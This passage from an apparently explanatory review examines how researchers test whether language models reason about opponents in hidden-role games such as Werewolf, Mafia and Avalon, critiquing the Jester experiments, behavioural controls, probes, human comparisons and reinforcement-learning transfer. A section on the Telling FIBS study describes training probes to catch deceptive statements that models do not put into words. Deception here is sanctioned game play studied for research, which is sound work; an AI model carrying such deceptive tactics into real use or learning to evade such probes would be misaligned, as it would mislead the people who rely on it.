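| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
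| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The Jester won 33 of the 60 games, and the werewolves won five. In 13 of GPT-4.1's 20 games, its werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day, and the Jester won all 13. Werewolves played by the other two models made this mistake in 20% to 50% of games, depending on the model, the lessons and which of the day's two votes is counted. Their prompts included the rule that they would lose if the Jester was exiled and a warning against voting for anyone who seemed too suspicious.

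Mittal then replaced the Jester with another villager and had GPT-4.1 play again. The villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% (apparently 9 of 26) of the matching games with a Jester. The samples are small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Another count, of 32 games with the same Jester set-up, puts the villagers' win rate at 28%.

In the 60 main games, each player name always had the same role when a model played under the same conditions, so GPT-4.1 might have been reacting to the Jester's name rather than its behaviour. Mittal checked this by running more GPT-4.1 games with the roles reassigned at random before each one. The werewolves still voted for the Jester on the first day in 72% of 32 games without lessons and 93% of 30 games with them, so the name can't explain the mistake.

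The Jester won 63% of the shuffled games without lessons and 93% with them. In the main games, GPT-4.1's Jester won seven games without lessons and six with them. Mittal suggests that the fixed names offered a shortcut that made the lessons less useful, but a one-game drop is too small to need an explanation.

### Did the players fail to reason?

Even a perfect reasoner can't always see through a good imitation, so Mittal is wrong to treat the Jester's win rate as a direct measure of failure to reason about incentives. Suppose the village reliably spots the two werewolves and the Jester as suspicious, can't tell them apart, and exiles them in random order. It wins only if it exiles both werewolves before the Jester, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, close to the 35% that GPT-4.1's villagers managed. A village's win rate could therefore fall from 100% to 33% because it lacked evidence,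 without any flaw in its reasoning.

GPT-4.1's 20 main games count against this charitable explanation. The Jester spoke on the first day in 13 of them, and the players exiled the Jester that day in all 13. A village choosing at random among three equally suspicious players would have exiled the Jester first about a third of the time. GPT-4.1's Jester must have stood out more than its werewolves did, and a player who took the warning seriously could have used that difference to tell them apart.

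In the other seven games, the Jester said nothing on the first day. Mittal attributes this to low bids for the right to speak. But the werewolves killed the Jester at night in these games, so the Jester was probably dead before the first debate in most of them. The villagers won six of the seven. GPT-4.1's villagers thus never won a main game in which the Jester spoke on the first day.

Mittal also tested whether the Jester could be recognised from the public transcripts. DeepSeek-V3.1 read the transcripts of 54 games, guessed the hidden roles, and identified the Jester 25% of the time. Mittal calls this chance because there are four roles, and concludes that the transcripts contained no sign of who the Jester was, in which case the villagers could hardly be blamed for missing it. But 25% is chance only for a judge that names each role equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right about 84% of the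 villagers, so it probably labelled most players villagers, and 25% on Jesters could then be well above chance. Checking this would require knowing how often it wrongly labelled other players the Jester. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also one of the three models under test, and may have missed the same signs as a judge that it missed as a player.

The werewolves' votes are stronger evidence of a failure, since they knew who their partners were. Even so, Mittal overcounts their mistakes by treating a night kill of the Jester as self-sabotage. The prompt told werewolves that they could kill the Jester at night, which uses up one kill but removes the danger of losing through the Jester's exile. A deliberate kill would suggest that the werewolves had understood the Jester's aims, but a kill on the first night, before anyone had spoken, would have been luck.

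GPT-4.1's werewolves also lost all 11 games without a Jester, so they were poor players to begin with. The villagers' perfect record may only mean that the werewolves were easy to spot. Villagers who reasoned carefully about incentives would have won those 11 games too, so the record doesn't show that these villagers relied on surface cues.

Alternatively, the models may have understood the Jester's incentive but failed to apply an unfamiliar rule when it mattered. Mittal replies that a model with a general weakness in following instructions would also have done badly without the Jester. That doesn't follow, because the instructions in ordinary Werewolf agree with a habit of exiling suspects, so a model can appear to follow them by relying on the habit.

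An evaluator can separate these explanations with three questions to a model playing a werewolf:

1. What happens if the village exiles the Jester?
2. Player 4 is the Jester. Will you vote for player 4?
3. Here is the debate, with the roles hidden. How will you vote?

A model that fails the first question doesn't know the rule. If it passes the first but fails the second, it knows the rule but doesn't apply it. Only a model that passes both and fails the third has trouble working out who the Jester is or allowing for the risk. The same approach works in Avalon, where the evaluator can ask what happens if the Assassin identifies Merlin, then tell the Assassin who Merlin is, and finally ask Merlin which player the Assassin probably suspects. Only the last question requires a player to reason about someone else's beliefs.

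All these results come from copies of one model playing each other, and only GPT-4.1 played the game without a Jester. They also provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Like the Jester's plan, Claude Opus 5.5's plot against the Saint in Clocktower, described earlier, depended on an exile that harms those who vote for it.

### Controls that remove a shortcut

Adding a Jester is one of several changes to a game that can distinguish reasoning about other players from following a simpler rule. Each change removes one shortcut but leaves others.

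| Change | If the model still does well, this did not explain its success | This still could |
|---|---|---|
| New names and settings | Associations with particular words | Cues such as hesitation, which survive the change |
| A changed rule | Habits from the usual version | Logic that ignores the other players' aims |
| A reversed incentive | A fixed link from cue to verdict | A second fixed rule, such as "spare the obvious suspect" |
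| The same evidence with different private knowledge | Answers that ignore who knows what | A rule of thumb for the less informed player |
| No dialogue | Tone and wording | Cues in votes or movements |
| A newly invented game | Remembered strategies | General skill at puzzles |

The researcher can apply several of these changes to one recorded game. For example, two copies of a model could read the same debate, one told that Red wins if exiled and the other that Red loses if exiled. Red's words are identical in both, so a model that goes only by how Red sounds will cast the same vote each time, while one that considers what Red wants should often change its vote. Reusing a recorded game also takes much less compute than playing new ones.

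*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) combined two of the controls by changing the setting and removing conversation. Models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, a model could make Olivia believe that a clock is still in the cupboard by sending her out before moving the clock. Each of 120 goals appeared in five settings that required the same reasoning: a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception.

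GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks, the highest rate among the six models tested. But the setting affected every model more than it affected the human participants, so the models' success depended partly on something other than the reasoning the tasks shared. The characters were also simpler than game opponents. They believed what they saw and had no aims of their own, so a model could succeed without considering what anyone wanted.

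Removing conversation from a hidden-role game also removes most of the evidence, because that evidence is in what players say. The crewmates in SocialGrid couldn't talk and often had no evidence to use. A less drastic control would replace each speech with a neutral summary of its claims, which would remove hesitation and emotional language but keep the contradictions.

Rocca and colleagues' word game, described in the previous section, keeps the evidence constant and varies what each player knows. An evaluator could run a similar test in Werewolf by showing the same debate to a villager and a werewolf. They should often vote differently, because the werewolf knows that certain suspects are innocent or might be the Jester. Werewolves played by GPT-4.1 often voted with the village when they should not have.

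Evaluators can also use accusations to vary a player's aims. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) describes a method that records what observers believe about both the accuser and the accused, before and after each accusation in Werewolf. A listener who treats accusations as a surface cue will suspect the accused more, whoever is speaking. A listener who considers motives should be less persuaded when the accuser would gain from the exile, and may start to suspect the accuser. But a fixed rule that aggressive players are werewolves would also make accusers look suspicious, so the evaluator would need to compare the same accusation from players who stand to gain different things.

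Asking for the same inference in several ways also helps. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) does this with conversations in which some people miss part of what is said. A model that answers one form of a question correctly but fails an equivalent one may have matched the wording. The best models of 2023 did much worse than people on this test, even with step-by-step reasoning or extra training.

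The wording of a game can mislead in a similar way. *InMind* (2025) recorded 30 full games of Avalon between people, who explained their strategy during play and looked back on it afterwards. It then tested whether language models could recognise and apply an individual player's way of reasoning. Two players can make the same move for different reasons, so this test requires more than predicting the move correctly. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o, often relied on particular words.

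The hardest control to provide is a game that is new to the models. People have played Mafia with a Jester for years, so the training data for all three of Mittal's models probably covered the role. A model could pass by repeating the advice to leave obvious suspects alone. New rules prevent this only until someone publishes them, and Ullman gave the same warning about his altered stories.

### Why written reasoning does not settle the matter

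A model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of opponent modelling. If a model playing a werewolf writes that Red wants to be exiled and then votes for someone else, this suggests that it considered Red's aims. But language models are trained on many explanations of this kind and can write a plausible one whatever led to the vote. A model can also reason well in writing and then act on something else.

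Slater and colleagues gave each task in two forms, so they could compare how well models describe beliefs with how well they act on them. In one form, the model had to create a set of beliefs by moving people and objects. In the other, it read a story that produced the same beliefs and answered questions about them. When the goal involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act. A fall in success rate from 80% to 33%, for example, would be a difference of that size. GPT-5 did about equally well in both forms, so not all language models have this gap.

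It is also difficult to judge from a text how deep the reasoning went, as the lessons that Mittal's Jesters wrote illustrate. One of DeepSeek-V3.1's lessons was to vote for someone other than the main suspect, so as to look like a werewolf, but only once the main suspect was gone, so as not to look like a villager. A program that searched for key phrases put 15% of DeepSeek's lessons, 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's in the most advanced category, for lessons that distinguish between two ways of appearing to others.

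DeepSeek wrote 52 lessons and GPT-4.1 wrote 42, so those percentages represent about eight lessons for DeepSeek and two for GPT-4.1. Two language models that sorted the same lessons ranked the three authors in the same order, but they agreed with the program on individual lessons no more often than chance. Whether a lesson counted as advanced reasoning about others therefore depended heavily on which model or program classified it.

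However, a model's written reasoning does affect its answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason several times about the same case, such as how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, and asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates. But a remark that Red hesitated can affect the answer just as well as a remark about what Red wants.

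The evaluator therefore has to test whether accurate information about an opponent helps the model, as well as whether changing that information affects its behaviour. Xie and colleagues gave a model they had trained by reinforcement learning either an opponent's true belief or one from a different situation. Swapping the beliefs changed the model's move in 10.3% of decisions, but having the true ones did not clearly improve its forecasts. The model responded to the stated belief but, unlike GPT-5.4 in the tests described earlier, did not use it reliably.

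A comparable test in Werewolf would change one sentence in a player's notes from "Red wants to survive" to "Red wants to be exiled" and leave the evidence unchanged. A player who uses that sentence to predict Red's behaviour should then make different predictions. Changing an unimportant sentence of the same length should have little effect on them.

### Is reliable prediction enough?

If a model did well under every change in the table of controls, some researchers would say that it models its opponents, because by that phrase they mean only this kind of performance. Others would want evidence about what happens inside the model.

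The first position comes from interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder cite a version from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. We treat one another this way when we judge from a card player's actions, without inspecting her brain, that she has seen through a bluff. The view also allows for a language model that does the same job as a human mind by very different means.

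Smolin and Wilder built a test from the idea without committing to it as a theory of belief. One part of the test used transcripts of Werewolf games between leading models. A model read what one non-werewolf player could see and answered 16 questions about whether another player was the werewolf. It had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as how to vote in the last round or whether to accept a bet.

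If the model has a single belief behind its answers, one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 should explain all of them. For a yes-or-no decision, the researchers assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* · log-odds of *z*,

where *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each question and *b* is positive. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 3, a belief of 50% gives a 50% chance of a vote for exile, and a belief of 70% gives a 93% chance. The researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

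This worked well for the strongest models. Predictions for these models typically scored between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, across Werewolf, a medical task and forecasts of social-science experiments. The weakest models scored much lower. Their answers were also inconsistent between two versions of the same decision, one presented as a bet and the other as a choice between two kinds of error, while GPT-5.6 Terra's answers hardly changed.

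The results are good evidence that strong models act on consistent beliefs about who is a werewolf, but they don't show that the models form those beliefs by considering what other players think or want. A model that judged everyone by hesitation alone could be consistent across all 16 questions. To test opponent modelling similarly, the researchers would have to infer what a model thinks another player believes, then use that to predict the model's choices after that player's incentives change.

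People who accept a behavioural standard can still disagree about which behaviour counts. Wang and Liu describe how Riemer and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to new partners. A model that predicts a werewolf's next vote but never changes its own play would have only literal theory of mind. Mittal also takes a behavioural approach, and states that the votes in the Jester games are not evidence about internal representations.

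The argument for examining a model's internals is that no list of controls is complete. A model may use a separate shortcut for each changed game an evaluator tries, then fail in the next one. Knowing how the model reaches its predictions would help researchers judge where those predictions would fail. But anyone who asks for internal evidence has to specify what would count, because a model might not store an opponent's belief in a form that a human would recognise.

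The behavioural standard seems more useful for most evaluators because they want to know how a model will play against new opponents, and success under many different changes is direct evidence of that. Internal evidence is most valuable when two explanations predict the same moves in every game the evaluator can practically run.

### Looking inside the model

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. Researchers have used probes to look for representations of other people's beliefs, and Xie and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2024), who report finding them in language models. Like the players, probes can succeed by relying on something that is only correlated with the answer.

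*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a set of statements for detecting when a speaker is being deceptive, taken from Werewolf games between seven models. Werewolves do most of the lying, so a probe might learn to recognise werewolves instead of lies. The set therefore contains 1,673 true and 1,673 false statements from the werewolves' side, and the same numbers from the village side.

Villagers seldom lie unprompted, so the researchers replayed villagers' turns with instructions to state a specific falsehood. This removes the first shortcut but may introduce another, because a probe might respond partly to the instruction that preceded every false statement from the village side. According to the study, probes can catch deception that models don't put into words, so they are a useful check on written reasoning. However, detecting that a speaker is lying doesn't show what the speaker thinks the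 listeners believe.

The study by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, discussed earlier, comes closest to opponent modelling, but their probe may have detected little more than a tally of past moves.

For stronger evidence, researchers could return to the game of Mafia described at the start and test whether a probe of Ben's internal activity can detect what he thinks Clara believes about Dev. The tests would need to include cases where Clara is mistaken, so that her belief differs from what Ben knows, and cases where different conversations lead her to the same belief. If the probe worked in all these cases, the researchers could alter the activity it reads so that it indicated that Clara distrusts Dev. Ben should then expect Clara to vote against Dev and choose his own vote accordingly, while still knowing which side Dev is on. If his view of Dev's role also changed, the probe would have found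 something other than his view of Clara's belief.

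## Comparing models with human players

If a model's votes find a werewolf 60% of the time, we can't tell whether that is good or bad without knowing how often people find one. To make the comparison, evaluators can seat people and models at the same table, ask a model what it would do at a given moment in a recorded human game, or have a judge look for the liars in transcripts of human games and model games.

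Only games in which people and models play together let people respond to what the model says, but those who recognise the machine may treat it differently from a person. With a recorded game, every model can be tested in the position a skilled human player faced, but that player's choice is treated as the right answer even if the player was merely lucky. Judges can use transcripts to compare games played years apart, but they may react to differences in style that have nothing to do with lying.

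### When players recognise the machine

In *Time to Talk* (2025), Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky added a language-model agent to 21 games of Mafia between people. The agent won about as often as the people did, but with 21 games, the margin of error on a win rate is about 20 percentage points either way. The players failed to identify the agent in more than 40% of cases, but they did identify it in about half or more, so many of them may have known which player was the machine.

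People may get better at spotting language models with practice. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students played a chat game in which GPT-4o mini impersonated each of them. With three students and three machines, a random vote for another player would pick a machine 60% of the time. The students picked a machine 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second, even though the machines had more personal information to imitate by then. The improvement could be chance (p = 0.10), and both rates may be high partly because each student could easily spot the machine claiming to be them. But the students' tactics also changed. They asked what colour the wall was, and when one asked how many people were in the chat, the machine answered six instead of three.

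Finding the machine was the aim of that game, but in Werewolf it is a distraction, because players may distrust a machine whatever its role. In *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 16 people each played five games of five-player Werewolf with four agents. The human player voted against a simple type of agent called ReAct in 88% of its games on average. It can hardly have been a werewolf that often, so people probably voted against it because it played clumsily.

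The researchers' own agent, CaM-Wolf, runs on Qwen2.5-72B, receives written descriptions of people's faces and gestures, and speaks through an animated avatar. It won 46.8% of its games, compared with 45.2% for the people and 20.0% for ReAct. With about 80 human games, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the difference between CaM-Wolf and the people is too small to show that either played better. Each person played with four machines, and might win more or less often at a table of people. Two of the 16 participants had never come across the game, and the language models behind the agents date from 2024.

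### GRAIL, an Avalon agent with a separate reasoner

GRAIL, an Avalon agent built by Rahimirad and colleagues, uses a program to infer roles and a language model to converse. It then follows a fixed rule, approving a proposed team only if every member is more likely good than evil. The game has four good players, two evil ones and no Merlin or Assassin, and GRAIL always plays on the good side.

The researchers wanted a separate program because smaller reasoning models made mistakes with simple constraints. Suppose two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a mission that fails, then Carol and Dave go on another that fails. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve is good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters didn't work this out.

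A simplified version of GRAIL's calculation shows how the program and the language model combine. Suppose GRAIL's fellow players are Jane, Kira, Luca, Mia and Paul. There are ten possible evil pairs, and each player is in four of them, so each has a 40% chance of being evil. Jane and Kira go on the first mission and it fails. If evil players always sabotage, this rules out the three pairs that contain neither Jane nor Kira. Jane and Kira are each in four of the remaining seven pairs, so their probabilities rise to 57%. Luca, Mia and Paul are each in two, so theirs fall to 29%.

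The language model then reads the discussion and outputs whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. GRAIL turns "up" into a prior probability of 0.5 + β, where β is a number the researchers choose. If β is 0.1 and the model outputs "up" for Jane, her prior is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, so every pair that includes her now counts one and a half times as much. The four pairs with Jane have a total weight of 6 and the three without her have a weight of 3, so her probability rises to 6/9, or 67%. Kira's falls to 50%, although the model left suspicion of her unchanged, because the two evil players are now more likely to include Jane.

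The real program uses a small neural network to estimate how the teams, votes and mission results bear on each player's role, rather than assuming that evil players always sabotage. The network was trained on more than 100,000 online games between people, with the chat removed. The program also compares the most likely set of roles in which a player is evil with the most likely set in which that player is good, instead of adding up all the possibilities.

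### GRAIL against people

Rahimirad and colleagues tested GRAIL with 44 college students. In each game, two students played the evil side against one student and three agents. Each group played once with GRAIL agents and once with agents that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and did their own reasoning. The students didn't know that any players were machines. Two groups played in the same room at once, so each student could see five others and assume they were all in one game.

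The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and GRAIL's true win rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. The study describes GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat people in a controlled experiment, but its opponents were novices. No games had four people on the good side, so we don't know whether a human team would have won more or fewer than 10.

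GRAIL's votes were better than the human players' at separating all-good teams from teams with an evil member. After each game, the evil players also rated how helpful the good players' comments had been, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Good player | Average rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 3.88 | 0.13 |
| Human | 3.57 | 0.20 |
| o4-mini | 2.95 | 0.21 |

Rahimirad and colleagues report that GRAIL's lead over people is significant (p = 0.035), but if the ratings are independent, the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, which would give a p-value of about 0.10. The test found no significant difference between players' ratings of GRAIL's and people's contributions to their team's success. GRAIL's lead over o4-mini is clearer, but players may have given GRAIL some credit for winning. Human teammates, who are better placed to judge whether advice helped them, gave GRAIL 3.69 and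 o4-mini 3.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 14 raters.

Some students noticed that they were playing with machines. This could have affected the results, because the machines were always on the good side. A student on that side who recognised all three machines could have concluded that the other two players were evil.

### How much of the inference was the language model's?

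GRAIL's success against people is mainly evidence about the program rather than the language model. In games between agents, the researchers removed the language model's judgements about suspicion, so it only wrote messages. The good side still won 75% of games with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tried. Restoring the judgements improved the results, so the conversation contained useful evidence. But when GRAIL relied on the language model's judgements alone, the smaller models did much worse.

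Llama 3.1's judgements of who was evil improved with model size. Rahimirad and colleagues treated each "up" as a claim that a player was evil and calculated an F1 score, which is high only if most of the accused are evil and most of the evil players are accused. The model scored 0.47 with 8 billion parameters, 0.60 with 70 billion and 0.73 with 405 billion. Two of the five other players are evil, so saying "up" for everyone would score about 0.57, which is higher than the smallest model's score.

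Language models may still be able to infer roles by themselves. The full-size DeepSeek-R1, without any such program, won 57 of 80 games as the good side against four kinds of automated opponent, and GRAIL won 60. GRAIL generated less than a tenth as much text, which matters in a live game with people waiting.

GRAIL's estimates were less certain against people than against models, and the language model's judgements changed them more. Rahimirad and colleagues take the lower certainty to mean that people were better at deception. Playing Merlin would require GRAIL to deceive other players and estimate what they believe about it. GRAIL never had to deceive anyone, and its program doesn't estimate those beliefs.

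### Scoring models against recorded players

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares models with experienced Werewolf players, using games from the televised programme *Panda Kill*. The data cover more than 80 games, over 100 hours of video and 48 players. For each game, the researchers picked out decisive moments from the point of view of the winning side's most valuable player. The model receives the public record up to each moment and has to choose what the player should do or say.

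The speech questions have nine options each and cover five skills: inferring roles, judging strategy, reasoning about deception, persuading others, and weighing alternative actions. In one question, the right answer is the move made by the MVP, a werewolf who publicly points out the two surviving players with special powers as a hidden signal for a partner to end the day early. The model has two other tasks: casting a vote, which counts as correct if it matches the MVP's, and naming the players on the opposing side.

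Song and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. Six of them scored as follows, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Model | All speech questions | Inferring roles | Persuading | Matching the MVP's vote | Naming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.720 | 0.620 | 0.877 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.778 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 | 0.516 | 0.795 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
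| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.602 | 0.481 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.488 | 0.415 | 0.601 | 0.552 | 0.575 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.317 | 0.282 | 0.346 | 0.364 | 0.496 |

Song and colleagues describe GPT-5 nano's speech score as close to random, but random guessing would score only 0.11. Most models did best at persuasion and considerably worse at inferring roles. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2025), a thesis that compares models' play with human games of Secret Hitler, also found that the models were better at conversation than at strategy.

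The scores don't show how far the models are from human level, because no other human players were tested against the MVP's choices. Another excellent player might disagree with the MVP about the best move and lose marks for it. GPT-5 mini was about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro at identifying opponents but far behind it on the speech questions, so a model can have a fair idea of who is on each side and still not choose what the MVP chose.

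Using winners' moves as the answer key also counts poor moves as correct when the player got lucky. Suppose players choose equally often between a sound move that wins 60% of games and a poor one that wins 40%. Then 40% of the winners will have made the poor move, and a model that always chose the sound one would agree with the winners only 60% of the time. Picking the MVP probably removes some of the lucky winners, but the MVP still comes from the side that won. A better key would come from asking several strong players to answer each question without knowing the result, and their agreement with one another would provide a human score to compare the models against.

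Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place is also suspect, because the researchers used it to write the questions and the wrong answers. It may recognise its own wrong answers more easily than other models do. An evaluator could check this by showing models the options without the game and seeing whether they still beat chance.

Song and colleagues ran one of the controls suggested in the previous section, replacing the players' speeches with neutral summaries. GPT-5's speech score went from 0.603 to 0.592, and its average on the two decision tasks went from about 0.617 to 0.625. Tone and phrasing therefore seem to have had little effect on its answers, although cues in what players claimed or how they voted may still have affected them.

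### Judging transcripts

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared deception in 35 Mafia games among copies of GPT-4o and 28 games among people recruited online. The model games had two mafia members and eight ordinary players, who could speak at any time. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, read each transcript up to the end of a given day, with the roles removed, and guessed which two players were mafia.

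| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia member correct | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| The same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Both correct | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Both correct, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, because the models' mafia were harder to find, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The model games had more players on average, so random guessing also does slightly worse on them, which explains about 2.5 of the 6.3 points between the two main scores. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The percentages come from 111 and 87 transcripts, but these are successive versions of the same 35 and 28 games, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate games would. The result also reverses on the fourth day, when the judge found at least one mafia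 member in 78% of nine model games and 62.5% of eight human games, although Kao and colleagues describe it as consistent across days.

The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and the people's averaged six. The model games also had more messages, so a typical one ran to nearly 30,000 words, compared with about 430 for a typical human game. The judge may have had trouble finding the relevant evidence in so much text. Kao and colleagues reply that it did better as the games went on and the transcripts grew. But later transcripts also show who died at night, and those players can't be mafia, so the judge could have improved despite the length.

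Even a reliable difference in detection may not reflect how well the Mafia members lie. They are also hard to find when innocent players seem suspicious, or when everyone sounds the same, as copies of one model tend to. Signs that give away a human liar may not give away a model. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyses model-written speeches from Chinese Werewolf, takes its candidate signs of lying from research on human deception but warns that this research doesn't validate them for language models.

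Human judges would remove the dependence on GPT-4 Turbo, but they could probably tell which games people had played. When two researchers from Schumacher's team read full transcripts of the students' chat game, they identified the machines about 92% of the time. Evaluators could make this harder by limiting all players to short messages, or by rewriting both sets of transcripts in the same style before judging.

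### The newest models have no human baseline

We found no published hidden-role match between people and the strongest models of late 2026. In the Clocktower games that Patel ran, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 played only against other models. Nobody can place human players on that benchmark's rating scale until some of them play a rated model.

Claims that models are above or below human level in hidden-role games therefore rest on tests of older models, such as GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and the 2025 models in *Beyond Survival*. Results from other games don't show how newer models compare with people in hidden-role games. CICERO outscored most of its human opponents at Diplomacy in 2022, but it was built for that game. GPT-5 did well in the inspection game and rock-paper-scissors, but without any conversation. People easily beat several models from around the start of 2026 at So Long Sucker,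 but nobody has a secret role in that game.

A fair comparison would start with games among experienced human players, then replace one player with a model while keeping the roles, rules and time limits the same. The other players would not know which games included a model, and would say after each game whether they thought they had played with one. Comparing results in each role would show whether the model did better or worse than the person it replaced. As with the test of whispering in Clocktower, detecting a ten-point difference in just one role would take nearly 400 games with the model and nearly 400 without it.

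## Testing whether training improves more than the practised game

Researchers can also find out what a model has learned about other players by training it on one game and then testing it under different conditions. If practising Werewolf taught the model to work out what others believe and want, it should also play better against new opponents, with new partners and in related games. If it only learned habits that beat the players it trained with, much of the improvement should disappear in these tests.

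The evaluator first measures the untrained model in every condition the test will include. The model then trains on some of the games against fixed opponents. The evaluator freezes the trained model so it can't learn during the test, then changes the opponents, the partners and the game one at a time. As a control, the untrained model plays with written advice in its prompt. If the advice helps as much as training did, the training may have taught little more than a few tips.

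The share of the improvement that survives a change is

(*T*₂ − *U*₂) / (*T*₁ − *U*₁),

where *T* and *U* are the win rates of the trained and untrained model, 1 stands for the practised conditions and 2 for the new ones. If training raises the win rate from 30% to 80% in the practised games and from 40% to 50% in new ones, 10/50 of the gain survives, or 20%.

### Training on wins and losses

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, ran such a test with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from 2025. The model practised three hidden-role games:

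- Werewolves.
- Undercover, where players describe a secret word and two of them hold a slightly different one.
- Insider, where players guess a word by asking yes-or-no questions, then look for the one who knew it all along.

The researchers held out three others:

- Spyfall, where everyone except a spy knows a secret location.
- Resistance, which is like Avalon without Merlin.
- Chameleon, where everyone except one player knows a secret word and gives a one-word clue to it.

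The model first imitated the turns of GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B in 292 games that those models had won. It then trained by reinforcement learning, playing one seat alongside frozen copies of its imitation-trained self, against Gemma 3 27B. The software played each starting position eight times and gave every game the credit

(*r* − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation),

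where *r* is the game's own reward. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the model wins two of the eight, each win gets a credit of 1.73 and each loss −0.58. Training makes every move from the winning games more likely and every move from the losing games less likely. The rules decide who won, so the model can't earn credit by impressing a judge. However, a pointless remark in a winning game earns as much as a perceptive one.

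The researchers then had each version play as a whole team against Gemma 3 27B, with 360 games of each kind. They repeated the training with a smaller and a larger model.

| Model | Practised games: untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement | New games: untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.2% | 48.9% | 80.8% | 19.7% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
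| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2% | 61.4% | 82.2% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 55.6% |

For the prompt-only control, GPT-5 wrote Qwen3-4B a strategy guide for each game. The guides raised Qwen3-4B's win rate by 8 points in the practised games and 4 in the new ones, or about 6 overall. GPT-5 had records of the untrained model playing all six games, so the guides drew on experience of the "new" games, whereas the trained model had never practised them.

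Advice might help a stronger model more. In *Social Gym and SPARTAN*, an earlier draft about this kind of guide, GPT-5 mini wrote guides for itself. With the first guide, its win rate rose from 23% to 50% as the werewolves but fell from 77% to 50% as the villagers, with each figure based on only 30 games. Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing from such guides except in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How much of the gain survived

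He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B against Qwen3.8-27B, a model it had never met in training. The gain from reinforcement learning shrank with each change:

| What differed from training | After imitation | After reinforcement | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 81.1% | 24.4 |
| The games | 39.7% | 54.4% | 14.7 |
| The opponent | 46.4% | 57.2% | 10.8 |
| Both | 31.9% | 37.5% | 5.6 |

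The 54.4% win rate in new games is a best case, because the researchers chose the version saved after 180 rounds of updates for doing best on the held-out games. In a repeat of the whole run, the win rate in new games reached 51.4% after 60 updates but fell to 38.1% after 180, slightly below the untrained model's. Ten runs of a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8%, about 7 points above the untrained model and 3 above the untrained model with a strategy guide. By the formula above, 33% of the total gain carried over to new games in the main run and about 17% in the lighter ones. Every run improved greatly in the practised games.

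Longer training made the model more specialised. Between updates 180 and 240, the main run's win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in practised games and fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in new ones.

The two sides also differed in how well their gains carried over to a new opponent. Over all six games, reinforcement learning raised the majority side's win rate by almost as much against Qwen3.8-27B (from 40.8% to 57.2%) as against Gemma, the training opponent (from 44.4% to 61.1%). The hidden side's win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, so its new way of deceiving worked only on the opponent it had practised against.

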